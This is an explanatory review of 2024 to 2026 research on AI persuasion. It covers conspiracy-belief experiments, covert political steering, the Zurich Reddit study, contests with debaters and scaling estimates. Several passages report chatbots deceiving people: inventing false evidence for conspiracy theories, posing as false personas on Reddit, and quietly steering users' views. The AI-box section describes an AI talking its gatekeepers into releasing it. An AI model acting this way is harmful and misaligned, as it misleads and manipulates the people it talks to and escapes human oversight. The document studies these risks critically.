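The best evidence on large changes of mind comes from studies of conspiracy believers. Believers have a reputation for ignoring counter-arguments, and many earlier attempts to persuade them had failed. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that short conversations with an AI could reduce conspiracy beliefs substantially, and that the reduction lasted. Later experiments traced the effect to the facts and evidence the AI supplied. The conversations worked even when people thought they were talking to a human expert.

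In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested whether talking to an AI still lowers belief in a conspiracy theory when few facts are available. They recruited people who believed conspiracy theories about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, within days of each event. Talking to the AI lowered belief by about 7 points in both cases, compared with a chat on another subject. Reading a list of the known facts lowered it much less. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was public about the gunman, the model relied less on evidence and more on the point that nobody yet knew enough to be sure.

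The longer-term results were mixed. Two months later, people who had discussed the first attempt on Trump's life with the AI were less likely to suspect a cover-up of a second attempt. But those who had discussed Kirk's death were as suspicious as anyone else about a later shooting at a church in Michigan.

The same technique can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans each name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. Ordinary GPT-4o, with its safeguards in place, had almost exactly the same effects and hardly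 ever refused.

People also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, said they had learned more from it and found it more collaborative. This may be partly because it told them that a theory they found tempting was right.

The researchers then told ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This hardly changed how well it talked people out of a theory, but its effect when arguing for one fell by about two thirds, to 4.6 points. The drop was partly because in about 15% of conversations the model did not argue for the theory, and often ended up arguing against it. Even without that instruction, however, conversations in which nearly everything the chatbot wrote was accurate could still persuade people of a false theory, because a selection of true facts can be misleading.

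The fourth experiment used newer models and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by 23.2 points, Grok 4 by 20.9 and Gemini 3 Pro by 16.1. These effects are bigger than GPT-4o's, although the volunteers were different and also had to write social media posts. Grok 4 was much more effective here than its last place on the minimum wage and college fees would suggest, and about 82% of the claims it made for the theories were false. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 mostly refused to mislead people and usually argued against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points. A chatbot's persuasiveness therefore depends partly on what its developer has trained it to refuse.

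### Is a 10-point shift a one-shot?

A shift of 10 points can sound trivial or alarming, depending on how one describes it. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that support for some policy averages 40 on the 0 to 100 scale, with a standard deviation of 25. (The standard deviation measures how widely people differ. On a bell-shaped curve, about two thirds of them fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The share of people above the midpoint of 50 is then

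$$1 - \Phi\left(\frac{50 - 40}{25}\right) = 1 - \Phi(0.4) \approx 34\%$$

where Φ(0.4) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point 0.4 standard deviations above its average. Now let a chatbot talk to everyone and move each person 10 points. The average becomes 50, so half of the people are above the midpoint. Support has gone from about 34% to 50%, which could decide a referendum.

Yet the chatbot has not drastically changed anyone's view in one conversation. Those who changed sides moved from mild doubt, between 40 and 50, to mild approval, between 50 and 60. Someone who began at 10 is now at 20 and still firmly against.

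The same totals could also result from the kind of persuasion Musk described. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on most people, but one person in six, all starting at 40 or below, moves up 60 points. The average shift is again 10 points, and about 51% of people end up above the midpoint, but the chatbot has reversed the opinions of a sixth of the population.

In the first experiment by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 7% of the people whom the chatbot tried to talk into a conspiracy theory moved by 40 points or more, as did 16% of those it tried to talk out of one. The results seem to fall between the two imaginary cases but closer to the first, with many people shifting a little and a few changing their minds.

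In this research, the word "one-shotted" best fits a participant in the second experiment whose belief changed sharply twice in one sitting. This person began 49% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%. During that chat, the participant wrote about the need to stand up to people in power. A second conversation then rebutted the false claims, and confidence dropped to 10%.

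The researchers chose that case because it was striking, and the 7% figure also has limits. All the volunteers had picked a theory they already half believed, so the figure is little guide to how people with firm views would respond. There was no control group, so some of the 7% may be people who would have given erratic answers anyway. Belief started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise and may explain some of the gap between 7% and 16%. The researchers see the gap as a possible sign that the truth has an advantage in producing large changes of mind, and they may be right, but these numbers don't establish it.

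The changes were also reversible. After the corrections, people on average believed their theory less than they had at the outset. The slang somewhat overstates the effect if people can be talked out of a belief within minutes, although in ordinary life nobody arranges a conversation to correct the first one.

People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in both directions. Frequent AI users were harder to persuade, and better-educated people were slightly harder to persuade. Politics, age and religion made no clear difference. Familiarity with AI seems to offer some protection, but even the quarter of people who were hardest to persuade changed their beliefs somewhat.

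### What happens outside an experiment?

In all these studies, the researchers pay volunteers to discuss a subject with a chatbot instructed to persuade them. Real users choose their own subjects and can close the window. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tried to measure how much these differences matter.

The researchers built their own chatbot service, which ran on two commercial models, and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks, the chatbot began quietly arguing against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. It raised the subject only when a conversation offered a natural opening, such as a question about jobs. Other participants used a normal chatbot for the whole period and then had a single conversation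 in which a chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

Eight weeks of quiet persuasion shifted opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. The one open conversation shifted it by 0.36, about ten times as much. The open conversation shifted votes for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points. The quiet campaign shifted them by about one point, which was too small to distinguish from chance.

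The quiet campaign failed mainly because the chatbot rarely brought up basic income. It did so in only about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to steer people towards economic subjects. When the argument did appear, it was brief, and people who heard it more often were no more persuaded. Users were also more likely than the control group to rate the chatbot as biased, and less willing to keep using it.

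This result is some evidence against the fear that a company could slowly shift its users' opinions without their noticing, at least by changing a chatbot's standing instructions. But Musk's word was "one-shotted", and a single intense conversation did change people's opinions, even though they rated it as far more of an attempt to persuade them than an ordinary chat.

Such encounters seem to be rare when people choose their own subjects. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot Claude, and requests for advice on how to vote in about 0.01%. But politics is a narrow test, because people also talk to chatbots at length about their health, money and relationships without being steered to those subjects. A bad argument there could do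 more harm than a changed opinion on the minimum wage.

The choice of volunteers may also inflate the measured effects. Velez and colleagues ran an ordinary online experiment on basic income with volunteers from Prolific. One conversation shifted opinion by 0.56 standard deviations with the Chinese model DeepSeek V3.2 and by 0.82 with Claude Sonnet 5, both well above the 0.36 for the registered voters. The two experiments were not identical, so the comparison is imperfect, but people who take surveys for money may be unusually willing to be persuaded. If so, many of the published effects are too large. On the other hand, 0.82 is an exceptionally large effect for a single conversation, and it came from one of the newest models tested in this way.

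Most of these studies record what people say they think, and much less often what they do. *AI can persuade people to take political actions*, a 2026 paper by Hackenburg and others, adds to the growing evidence on behaviour. But people's beliefs can change without a matching change in their actions. In the last of the conspiracy experiments, volunteers wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they were to share it. Those whom Claude, Grok or Gemini had talked into a theory believed it much more strongly, but were only slightly more willing, if at all, to promote it in public. Those talked out of a theory became much less willing to spread it.

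## Are AI systems already more persuasive than people?

Musk's phrase "super persuasive" implies a comparison with humans, and the result depends on which humans. The lowest standard is to be more persuasive than an average person. A higher one is to beat people who persuade for pay or have trained for years. The highest, superhuman persuasion, requires beating the best persuaders alive. Researchers have compared AI with computer science students, Reddit users, charity canvassers and world champion debaters.

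### Ordinary people

Francesco Salvi and colleagues tested the lowest standard in *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025). People debated political questions live against either a human or GPT-4, which had personal information about its opponent in some debates but not others. GPT-4 was more likely than the human debaters to increase agreement with its side. But the humans had no financial reason to try hard. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a weakness of much of the early research.

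Other experiments gave different results, and Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, combined seven studies with 17,422 participants, including 300 in each version of Salvi's debates. The studies used different scales. To make them comparable, the team divided each gap between AI and humans by the standard deviation, which gives a measure called Hedges' g (the full version adds a correction for small samples):

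$$g \approx \frac{\text{average result for AI} - \text{average result for humans}}{\text{standard deviation}}$$

The average effect size (g) was 0.02, with a margin of error from about −0.05 to 0.09. On a 0 to 100 scale with a standard deviation of 25, that is a lead of half a point, or effectively zero.

The individual results varied far more than chance would explain, because the comparisons had little in common. In some, GPT-3, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote vaccination messages of under 200 words, while in others Claude 3.7 Sonnet argued about politics over several rounds. Human messages tended to be more vivid and personal and AI messages more analytical, so AI may be better suited to factual topics than to emotional ones.

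When Hölbling and colleagues considered model, format and topic together, AI did better in conversations than in single messages, and better on health than on politics. These factors seemed to explain 82% of the variation between studies. But a calculation with that many factors and only 12 results can fit almost any data, and this one also put GPT-3 ahead of GPT-4, which is hard to believe.

*AutoSynthesis* (Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues, 2026) had a team of AI agents redo the review from scratch. The agents found eight usable studies, five of which were in the original review, and put g at 0.14, or about 3.5 points on the same scale. This time the margin of error excluded zero. One of the eight studies should not have been included, because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether they changed their minds. The developers count the two averages as close agreement. However,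 a few changes to the choice of studies and the calculations were enough to move the result from no clear difference between AI and people to a small advantage for AI.

Neither average is much of a guide to present systems, because pooling GPT-3 with its successors can understate how persuasive the newest models are.

### Amateurs with money at stake

Liu and colleagues had 888 people take an online quiz of ten questions, each with two possible answers, and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person who earned more for persuading them. On about half of the questions, the persuader had to argue for the wrong answer.

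People working alone got 70% of answers right. An honest Claude raised that to 82%, and an honest human raised it to 78%. When the persuader lied, people got 55% right with Claude and 62% with a human, so Claude's lies lowered accuracy about twice as much. The human persuaders were members of the public who could earn a bonus, so this result only just meets the middle standard.

Claude's lead also shrank as the quiz went on. It was about 13 points more successful than the humans on the first question, and lost about a point of that lead with each question after that. The decline came mainly when it was arguing for wrong answers. After quiz-takers had caught it in a lie, they followed its advice 61% of the time, down from 73%, while catching a human in a lie made no such difference. If this holds more widely, AI has its biggest advantage in a first encounter, before anyone has caught it lying,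 which slightly supports Musk's use of the term "one-shotted".

The result also depends on the model. In a follow-up, Liu and colleagues found that DeepSeek v3 was not clearly more persuasive than humans overall, though it was still better at misleading people. This comparison is weaker evidence because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

*Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) tested written appeals instead of conversations. Participants read six social media posts for cancer charities, half written by GPT-4.5 and half by people, and could give away any part of a 10-cent bonus. In the first experiment, the human writers were 16 students and graduates trained in behavioural science. The average AI post received 14.2% of the bonus and the average human post 12.7%. In the second, 164 ordinary Americans competed to write the posts that raised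 the most money, with $10 prizes for the top ten. The AI's lead was larger this time, with the average AI post receiving 13.3% and the average human post 10.5%.

The donations were real, but the gap between AI and human posts was less than a third of a cent per post. Readers also saw all six posts on one page, so the AI posts may have drawn money away from the human ones without raising much more in total. None of the writers was a professional fundraiser. Posts tailored to the reader's age, sex, politics and religion raised more money than generic posts only in the second experiment, and tailoring posts to the wrong kind of reader never helped.

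### The Reddit experiment

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI on people who, unlike the participants in the experiments above, did not know they were part of a study. They chose r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where almost four million users can post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters who change their minds award a "delta" to the commenter who persuaded them.

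The researchers randomly assigned each new post to receive one of three kinds of reply. Some replies were based on the post alone. Others also used a model's guesses about the poster's sex, age, ethnicity, location and politics, drawn from up to 100 earlier posts and comments. The rest came from a model trained on comments that had won deltas. For each reply, the software produced 16 drafts, a model picked one through a knockout tournament, and the winner was posted from an account that looked like an ordinary user's.

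The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) reports that 18% of the personalised replies won a delta, compared with 17% of the generic ones, 9% of those in the forum's own style and 3% of human comments. The personalised replies also did better than about 98% of "experts", meaning active users who had already earned at least 30 deltas.

This comparison favors the AI because the 3% includes comments that people wrote quickly, while the AI posted only the best of 16 attempts. The team left out more than half of the 1,061 posts it had replied to because they had since been deleted. The Decoder reports a total of 1,783 AI comments and 137 deltas, a success rate of about 8%.

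The forum's moderators said the accounts also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). Some of the AI's success may be due to this lying, since an invented life story might be just as persuasive if a human invented it. The results still suggest that AI could match good human arguers outside the laboratory, at least among people who had asked for counter-arguments.

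The project raises serious ethical objections, because the users had not consented and the forum banned AI comments. According to iAfrica, the instructions to the models included a false statement that the users had given informed consent. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the project "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether members would still trust that they were talking to people and, if not, whether the forum could still serve its purpose.

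The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rules but argued that the subject was too important not to study and that disclosure would have made the study impossible. They said they had checked every comment for harm. The university's ethics committee had approved the project. The university later gave the lead researcher a formal warning but described the risks as minimal. Reddit's top lawyer said the company was considering legal action, and the university said the results would stay unpublished, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

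The researchers' defence is weakest on the false identities. The experiment had to hide that an AI wrote the comments, but it could have done so without having the AI pose as a rape survivor. Since a researcher read every comment, the false claim is hard to call an oversight.

### Champions and professionals

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on how AI compares with expert persuaders. Between October 2025 and May 2026, the researchers ran 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, and a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

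The team worked unusually hard to find good human persuaders and motivate them. They selected talented amateurs through a four-round tournament among 1,154 people, inviting roughly the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for a top prize of £1,000. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

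The table shows how far each group moved people, in points, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Their effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary volunteers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

Among people who initially opposed a proposal, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% of those who talked to humans, depending on which group of humans they talked to.

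The team then coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions. The debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they made about 50% more claims but were not clearly more persuasive. Their effect was 9.7 points, still about 4 points below the AI's.

AI was also better than the canvassers at raising money, which is their job. Claude Opus 4.6 and 18 canvassers each tried to raise money for Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had previously raised more than £800,000. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, people gave about 7p more after talking to a canvasser and about 21p more after talking to Claude. This gap is far bigger than the one Caffier and colleagues found, perhaps because a model can do more in a ten-minute conversation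 than in a 280-character post.

These effects mostly faded. Five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was too small to detect. About four and a half months after the charity conversations, neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

### How much of the lead is volume?

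The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each. The AI wrote 294 words in under a second.

Hackenburg and colleagues tested how much this difference mattered by making the AI write messages of about 55 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending them. Its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across all the groups of humans and AI systems, the number of claims predicted persuasion very closely, and better than the number of accurate claims did. People seemed largely unable to tell which claims were false.

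This fits the large British study of 19 models, which found that persuasion rose with the number of claims. But slowing the AI down changed the length and timing of its messages as well as the number of claims, so the experiment shows that the AI's output affects persuasion, but not that facts are the reason.

Volume does not explain everything, either. At human length and speed, the AI had about the same effect as the coached debaters, nearly 10 points, which is twice the effect of the ordinary volunteers. By this rough reckoning, which compares people from different experiments, volume accounts for 3 or 4 points of the AI's 8-point lead over ordinary people and for all of its lead over the coached debaters. (Even the tie slightly flatters the AI. People exchanged more messages with it than with the debaters, so it still wrote about a quarter more in total.)

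The charity posts are further evidence that AI has some advantage besides length, because every writer had the same character limit. In the first experiment, the AI's posts were slightly shorter than the human ones but raised slightly more money. The AI's posts used longer words, were harder to read, and had more moral language and a more positive tone, though nobody has shown that these features increased donations.

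Confident wording is another possible explanation. In the quiz, Claude used more words such as "completely" and "totally" than the human persuaders, and Liu and colleagues found that this might account for part of its success. In the contest with the debaters and canvassers, however, the AI systems used fewer such words than the humans and still won.

AI replies also tend to be more agreeable. In *I understand your perspective* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026), three older models answered posts from r/ChangeMyView, and nearly every reply expressed trust in the poster, often with a phrase like the paper's title. In 83% of cases, paid readers thought the AI reply was more likely to change the poster's mind than a human reply that had actually changed it. The readers were guessing what would persuade someone else, and the result may mainly show that people like reading polite, well-organised text.

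Sounding persuasive is also different from arguing well. For *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue*, Robinson, Williams and colleagues (2026) staged 192 debates involving 13 computer science students and nine AI set-ups built on GPT-4o, Grok 3 and Mistral Medium. Readers of short excerpts ranked all nine AI set-ups above every student. Under formal rules of argument, however, a student came first and students took half of the top ten places. The second ranking is flawed because a debater could lose by conceding, and each AI judged for itself whether it had conceded. A model that tends to defer could therefore lose a debate that a less deferential model would not.

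### Which standards have AI systems met?

In written conversations with strangers, AI systems have met the first two standards. They are clearly more persuasive than ordinary people, and they have beaten professional canvassers and elite debaters who had time to prepare and good reasons to win. Earlier studies found an average difference near zero between AI and people, which is consistent with these results because those studies mostly tested weaker models and often used short messages.

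It is harder to tell whether AI is more persuasive than even the best human persuaders. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the effect of each of 318 human persuaders separately. The highest estimate, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, below the AI's average of 13.9. Their method pulls individual estimates towards the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader, but without that adjustment, no more people appeared to beat the AI than would be expected by chance. People who can persuade strangers by text better than these models are therefore probably very rare, if they exist.

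But the experiments had people type to strangers, and few of history's great persuaders worked that way. Debaters also train to impress judges, not to change an opponent's mind. The team acknowledge that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better, as might people whose audience already knows and trusts them. The experiments also stopped the humans from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply, both of which a real campaigner could do.

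A spoken contest might be much closer. The debaters typed about 34 words a minute, but people can speak at around 150, and an AI could not speak much faster and still be understood, so it would lose most of its advantage in volume. The debaters' voices and faces might also help them, although Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text.

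AI has therefore not been shown to meet the third standard. It beat the champions when it could write without a length limit and tied with them when its length was limited, but nobody in these experiments tested it against the best human persuaders in the settings where they are most persuasive. The newest models in the contest, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were no longer the latest by the end of 2026, so AI's lead in text may have grown since.

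## Would a far more capable AI be far more persuasive?

If Musk's "super intelligences" are systems well beyond those of 2026, his prediction depends on how much more persuasive AI becomes as it improves. So far the gains have been slow, with bigger models adding only a few points at a time. People who expect extreme persuasion think some other kind of progress will add far more, while their critics think human minds set a limit that no machine can pass.

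### How persuasion grows with size

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, had 24 language models write 720 short messages on ten American policy issues, then tested how much each message changed readers' views in an experiment with 25,982 people. A message from an average-sized model, with about 38 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), moved readers 5.8 points. Bigger models were more persuasive, but only in line with the logarithm of their size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of points.

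A logarithm counts multiplications. The ordinary (base 10) logarithm of 10 is 1, that of 100 is 2 and that of 1,000 is 3, so each tenfold rise in a number adds the same amount to its logarithm. The team used the natural logarithm, written ln, which behaves in the same way except that each tenfold rise adds about 2.3. Their fitted line is

$$\text{effect} \approx 5.77 + 1.26 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{parameters}}{37.9\text{ billion}}\right)$$

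A tenfold increase in size therefore adds 1.26 × 2.3, or about 2.9 points. Growing from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters adds as many points as growing from 100 billion to a trillion, although the second increase takes a hundred times as many new parameters.

The researchers also looked for the reason bigger models did better. They scored each message on length, reading difficulty, and moral and emotional language, and gave it a basic score for being coherent, on topic and arguing for the assigned side. Only the basic score reliably predicted persuasion, and once they controlled for it, model size no longer made a clear difference. The best models of 2024 already had full marks on that score, so the researchers expected little further gain from size and put the ceiling for a single message at about 12 points, though they said models trained specifically to persuade might exceed it.

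Conversations follow a similar pattern. In the British study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computing power used in training and found that a tenfold rise added 1.59 points. The earlier figure of 2.9 points per tenfold rise in parameters is similar when converted to computing power. Training takes computing power roughly in proportion to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a developer who increases both tenfold needs a hundred times the computing power. The 2.9 points are then equivalent to about 1.45 points per tenfold rise in computing power.

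Newer models have mostly been only modestly more persuasive, too. The most persuasive off-the-shelf model in the British study shifted people's views by 11.8 points. The AI systems that later beat champion debaters averaged 13.9, and some of that gain may be due to longer conversations and better instructions. But in the experiments on conspiracy theories, Claude Opus 4.6 had a much larger effect than GPT-4o, though the two were tested on different volunteers.

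### From 10 points to 50

A 50-point shift would turn a firm opponent at 25 into a firm supporter at 75, which is close to what "one-shotted" implies. If the trend for conversations continued unchanged, the number of tenfold rises in computing power needed to get there from 10 points would be

$$\frac{50 - 10}{1.59} \approx 25$$

Twenty-five tenfold rises multiply the computing power by 10²⁵. Hackenburg and colleagues use an estimate of about 4.6 × 10²⁶ calculations for training Grok-3-beta. On chips about as efficient as those of 2024, a training run 10²⁵ times larger would use more energy than the Sun gives off in 200,000 years. The slope is uncertain, and within its margin of error the number of tenfold rises needed could be anywhere from 19 to 37. Even 19 would take the Sun's total output for about three months.

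This calculation is not a reliable forecast. The researchers fitted their line to models spanning fewer than five tenfold increases, so extending it by 25 more could give an estimate that is far too high or far too low. The line must also flatten eventually, because the scale stops at 100 and someone who starts at 70 can move up only 30 points. But the calculation does make it implausible that current methods would produce extreme persuasion just by using more computing power.

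However, AI developers also change how they train models. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable than those of 2024, and much of the improvement came from better training methods. A trend line that relates persuasion to computing power cannot account for the effect a new ability would have, such as planning an argument over several months.

### Training a model to persuade

Most of the models in these experiments were trained to be helpful assistants, and their skill at persuasion was a by-product. Training a model specifically to persuade is an obvious way to exceed the trend, and so far it has brought moderate gains.

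In their October 2026 study of successive training stages, Dalmiere and colleagues started with an open-source model of only 8 billion parameters. Most of its tendency to refuse requests had already been removed, but it still declined to write persuasive text until the team trained it on articles from conspiracy websites. They then trained it to imitate a collection of persuasive arguments, and this second stage raised its effect on readers by 73%, from 0.10 to 0.18 on the study's own scale. Neutral text scored 0.06.

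In the last stage, the researchers gave the model pairs of arguments for the same claim and trained it to favour the one that had changed more minds. This added almost nothing. They suggest that the model had already learned most of what it could from the data, since both stages used the same collection of arguments.

Hackenburg and colleagues found roughly the opposite in Britain, where imitating successful conversations gained almost nothing and using a second model to pick the best of several draft replies gained 2.3 points. The most likely reason for the difference is that an ordinary chatbot can already produce well-made arguments, so it has less to learn from them than a model just trained on conspiracy websites.

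Choosing among drafts also has diminishing returns. Suppose the persuasiveness of a model's drafts follows a bell curve and the scoring model always picks the best one. The best of 12 drafts would be about 1.6 standard deviations above the average, the best of 1,000 about 3.2, and the best of a million only 4.9. If choosing from 12 drafts gains 2.3 points, choosing from a million would gain about 7. A real scoring model would do worse, because with a million drafts to choose from, it would often pick one it had mistakenly scored too high.

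Neither team had much data by the standards of the AI industry. The British scoring model learned from about 56,000 conversations, while a popular chatbot or social network might record millions of reactions in a day. There is also money for this work. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), an essay on what very fast AI progress would bring, estimates that the world spends about ten billion dollars a year on propaganda and hundreds of billions on digital advertising. Companies that advertise online can quickly see what works and try again, but clicks and purchases are much easier to record than changes of mind, so this feedback would train a model to sell things to people more readily than to change their beliefs.

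### Persuasion outside a single chat

A more capable AI might also change minds by means that a ten-minute experiment leaves out, and long relationships are probably the most important. About 40% of a conversation's effect remains after a month. If the effect fades at a steady rate, about 80% survives each week. Someone who had one such conversation every week, each adding 10 points, would drift towards a total shift of

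$$\frac{10}{1 - 0.8} = 50 \text{ points}$$

That is the same 50 points that would otherwise take 25 tenfold increases in computing power, and it requires no improvement in AI. But it assumes that the twentieth conversation works as well as the first, which is almost certainly wrong, because the chatbot would use its best arguments early and the listener would tire of the subject. In the eight-week experiment by Velez and colleagues, people who heard the chatbot's subtle arguments more often were no more persuaded. Those arguments were brief asides, though, and a daily companion whom the user trusts might do better.

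Large numbers of AI agents could also work together. Ten thousand accounts that seem to belong to different people can make an unpopular opinion look normal. People reasonably treat the views of others as evidence, so this could influence someone whom no single argument would persuade.

An AI could also control what a person sees. The chatbots in the experiments had to compete with everything else their listeners read and heard. A system that chose someone's news, ranked their search results and answered their questions could leave out opposing arguments altogether. Even a dull argument might then be enough, because the person would never hear the reply. As with the use of many agents, a mediocre AI could do this if its owner let it.

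### The case for extreme persuasion

The best-known forecast came from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who predicted in October 2023 that AI would achieve "superhuman persuasion" well before it surpassed humans in general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes" (University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces the post). His claim is in one respect bolder than Musk's, because it does not require superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

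Three years later, Altman's prediction looks about half right. AI systems have outdone champion debaters and professional canvassers in text conversations, which few people expected in 2023. But they have also overtaken leading experts in parts of mathematics, so it is no longer obvious that persuasion came first. Altman's concern also seems to have changed. In October 2025, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that accidental persuasion by AI worried him more than an intentional takeover (Conversations with Tyler, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, 2025). He presumably meant that a chatbot used by a large part of humanity could shift what people think without anyone planning it.

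A much older argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on the dangers of AI. Around 2002 he kept meeting people who thought a superintelligence would be safe if its makers sealed it in a computer and communicated with it only by text. He replied that it would talk its makers into releasing it. When people insisted that nothing it said could change their own minds, he offered to play the AI himself.

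In this game, called the AI-box experiment, one player acts as an imprisoned AI and the other as a gatekeeper who can free it. They chat by text for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper voluntarily lets the AI out, so verbal tricks and real-world bribes do not count. The gatekeeper can resist by any means, including simply refusing to be convinced, and receives a small sum for keeping the AI in. Neither player may reveal the conversation.

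Yudkowsky played the AI in March 2002 for $10 and in July 2002 for $20, and both gatekeepers let him out. He later played three more games for higher stakes, won the first, lost the other two and then stopped playing. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, another player, Tuxedage, reported two wins, one as the AI and one as the gatekeeper.

A single win by a human player in these games is enough to refute the claim that no words could ever make a determined person give in. But the games are useless for estimating how often this kind of persuasion would succeed. Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". The gatekeepers were volunteers interested in the future of AI, and they knew that releasing the AI would hurt nobody because a man in a chat room was playing it. A gatekeeper might even have lost on purpose to make the public take the danger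 seriously, and nobody can check because the conversations are secret.

The rules also remove most of the defences people have in ordinary life. The gatekeeper is not allowed to leave early or consult friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can declare that the week has passed. Defenders of the game reply that a real gatekeeper would have to hold out for years against something much cleverer than Yudkowsky. This is a fair point about guarding a superintelligence, but it has little bearing on ordinary chatbot users, who can walk away.

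The other main argument for extreme persuasion is an analogy with board games. In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, by four games to one. By the following year, a successor that learned only by playing against itself had beaten that version of AlphaGo by 100 games to none. People had studied Go for more than two thousand years, yet the masters were still far from the limit of how well it can be played. Great persuaders may likewise have found only a small part of what can be done with words.

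But not every game has so much room for improvement. A perfect player of noughts and crosses can only draw against a sensible ten-year-old. How much skill matters among humans helps show which kind of game persuasion is. A Go champion beats a casual player practically every time. In persuasion, years of training seem to make surprisingly little difference. In the contest that Hackenburg and colleagues ran, elite debaters moved people less than 4 points further than ordinary volunteers did. Within each group, once the researchers had allowed for chance, a typical persuader was less than a point from the average.

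Hackenburg and colleagues note that human players of board games improve after exposure to superhuman programs, but coaching did not clearly help the debaters. The AI also only tied with the debaters when it had to write at their length and speed. These results also suggest that the limit on how persuasive short text can be is low, and that champions and AI systems are both already near it.

Believers in extreme persuasion can reasonably reply that every persuader in that contest, human or AI, learned from very little feedback, because it is hard to find out whether an argument has changed someone's mind. AlphaGo's successor, by contrast, played millions of games with an exact result for each. If a company could simulate human listeners accurately enough for a model to practise on them, the model might discover methods that no debater has tried. Nobody has published evidence that such simulations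 are accurate enough, and a model that practised on poor ones would learn to persuade the simulations rather than real people.

### The case for a ceiling

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist at France's national research centre, argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us assume. In a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, he says that communication lasts only if it benefits both sides on average. If listeners mostly received lies or noise, they would evolve to ignore messages, much as cave animals lose their sight. Humans depend on what others tell them for almost everything, so he reasons that our ancestors must have been able to sort good information from bad.

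Mercier thinks humans evolved to be more open to communication than other apes, rather than starting out gullible and slowly becoming suspicious. Chimpanzees generally ignore a person who points to where something is, because they have little reason to trust one another. Humans could safely become more open because they check what they hear. Mercier calls this checking "open vigilance". People weigh a message against what they already believe, and consider who sent it and whether the argument is good.

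Mercier believes that our usual mistake today is to reject things that are true. Most people who refuse vaccines, for example, have heard the correct information and dismissed it. On this view, propaganda and advertising rarely change public opinion much, and people would also resist better propaganda written by a machine.

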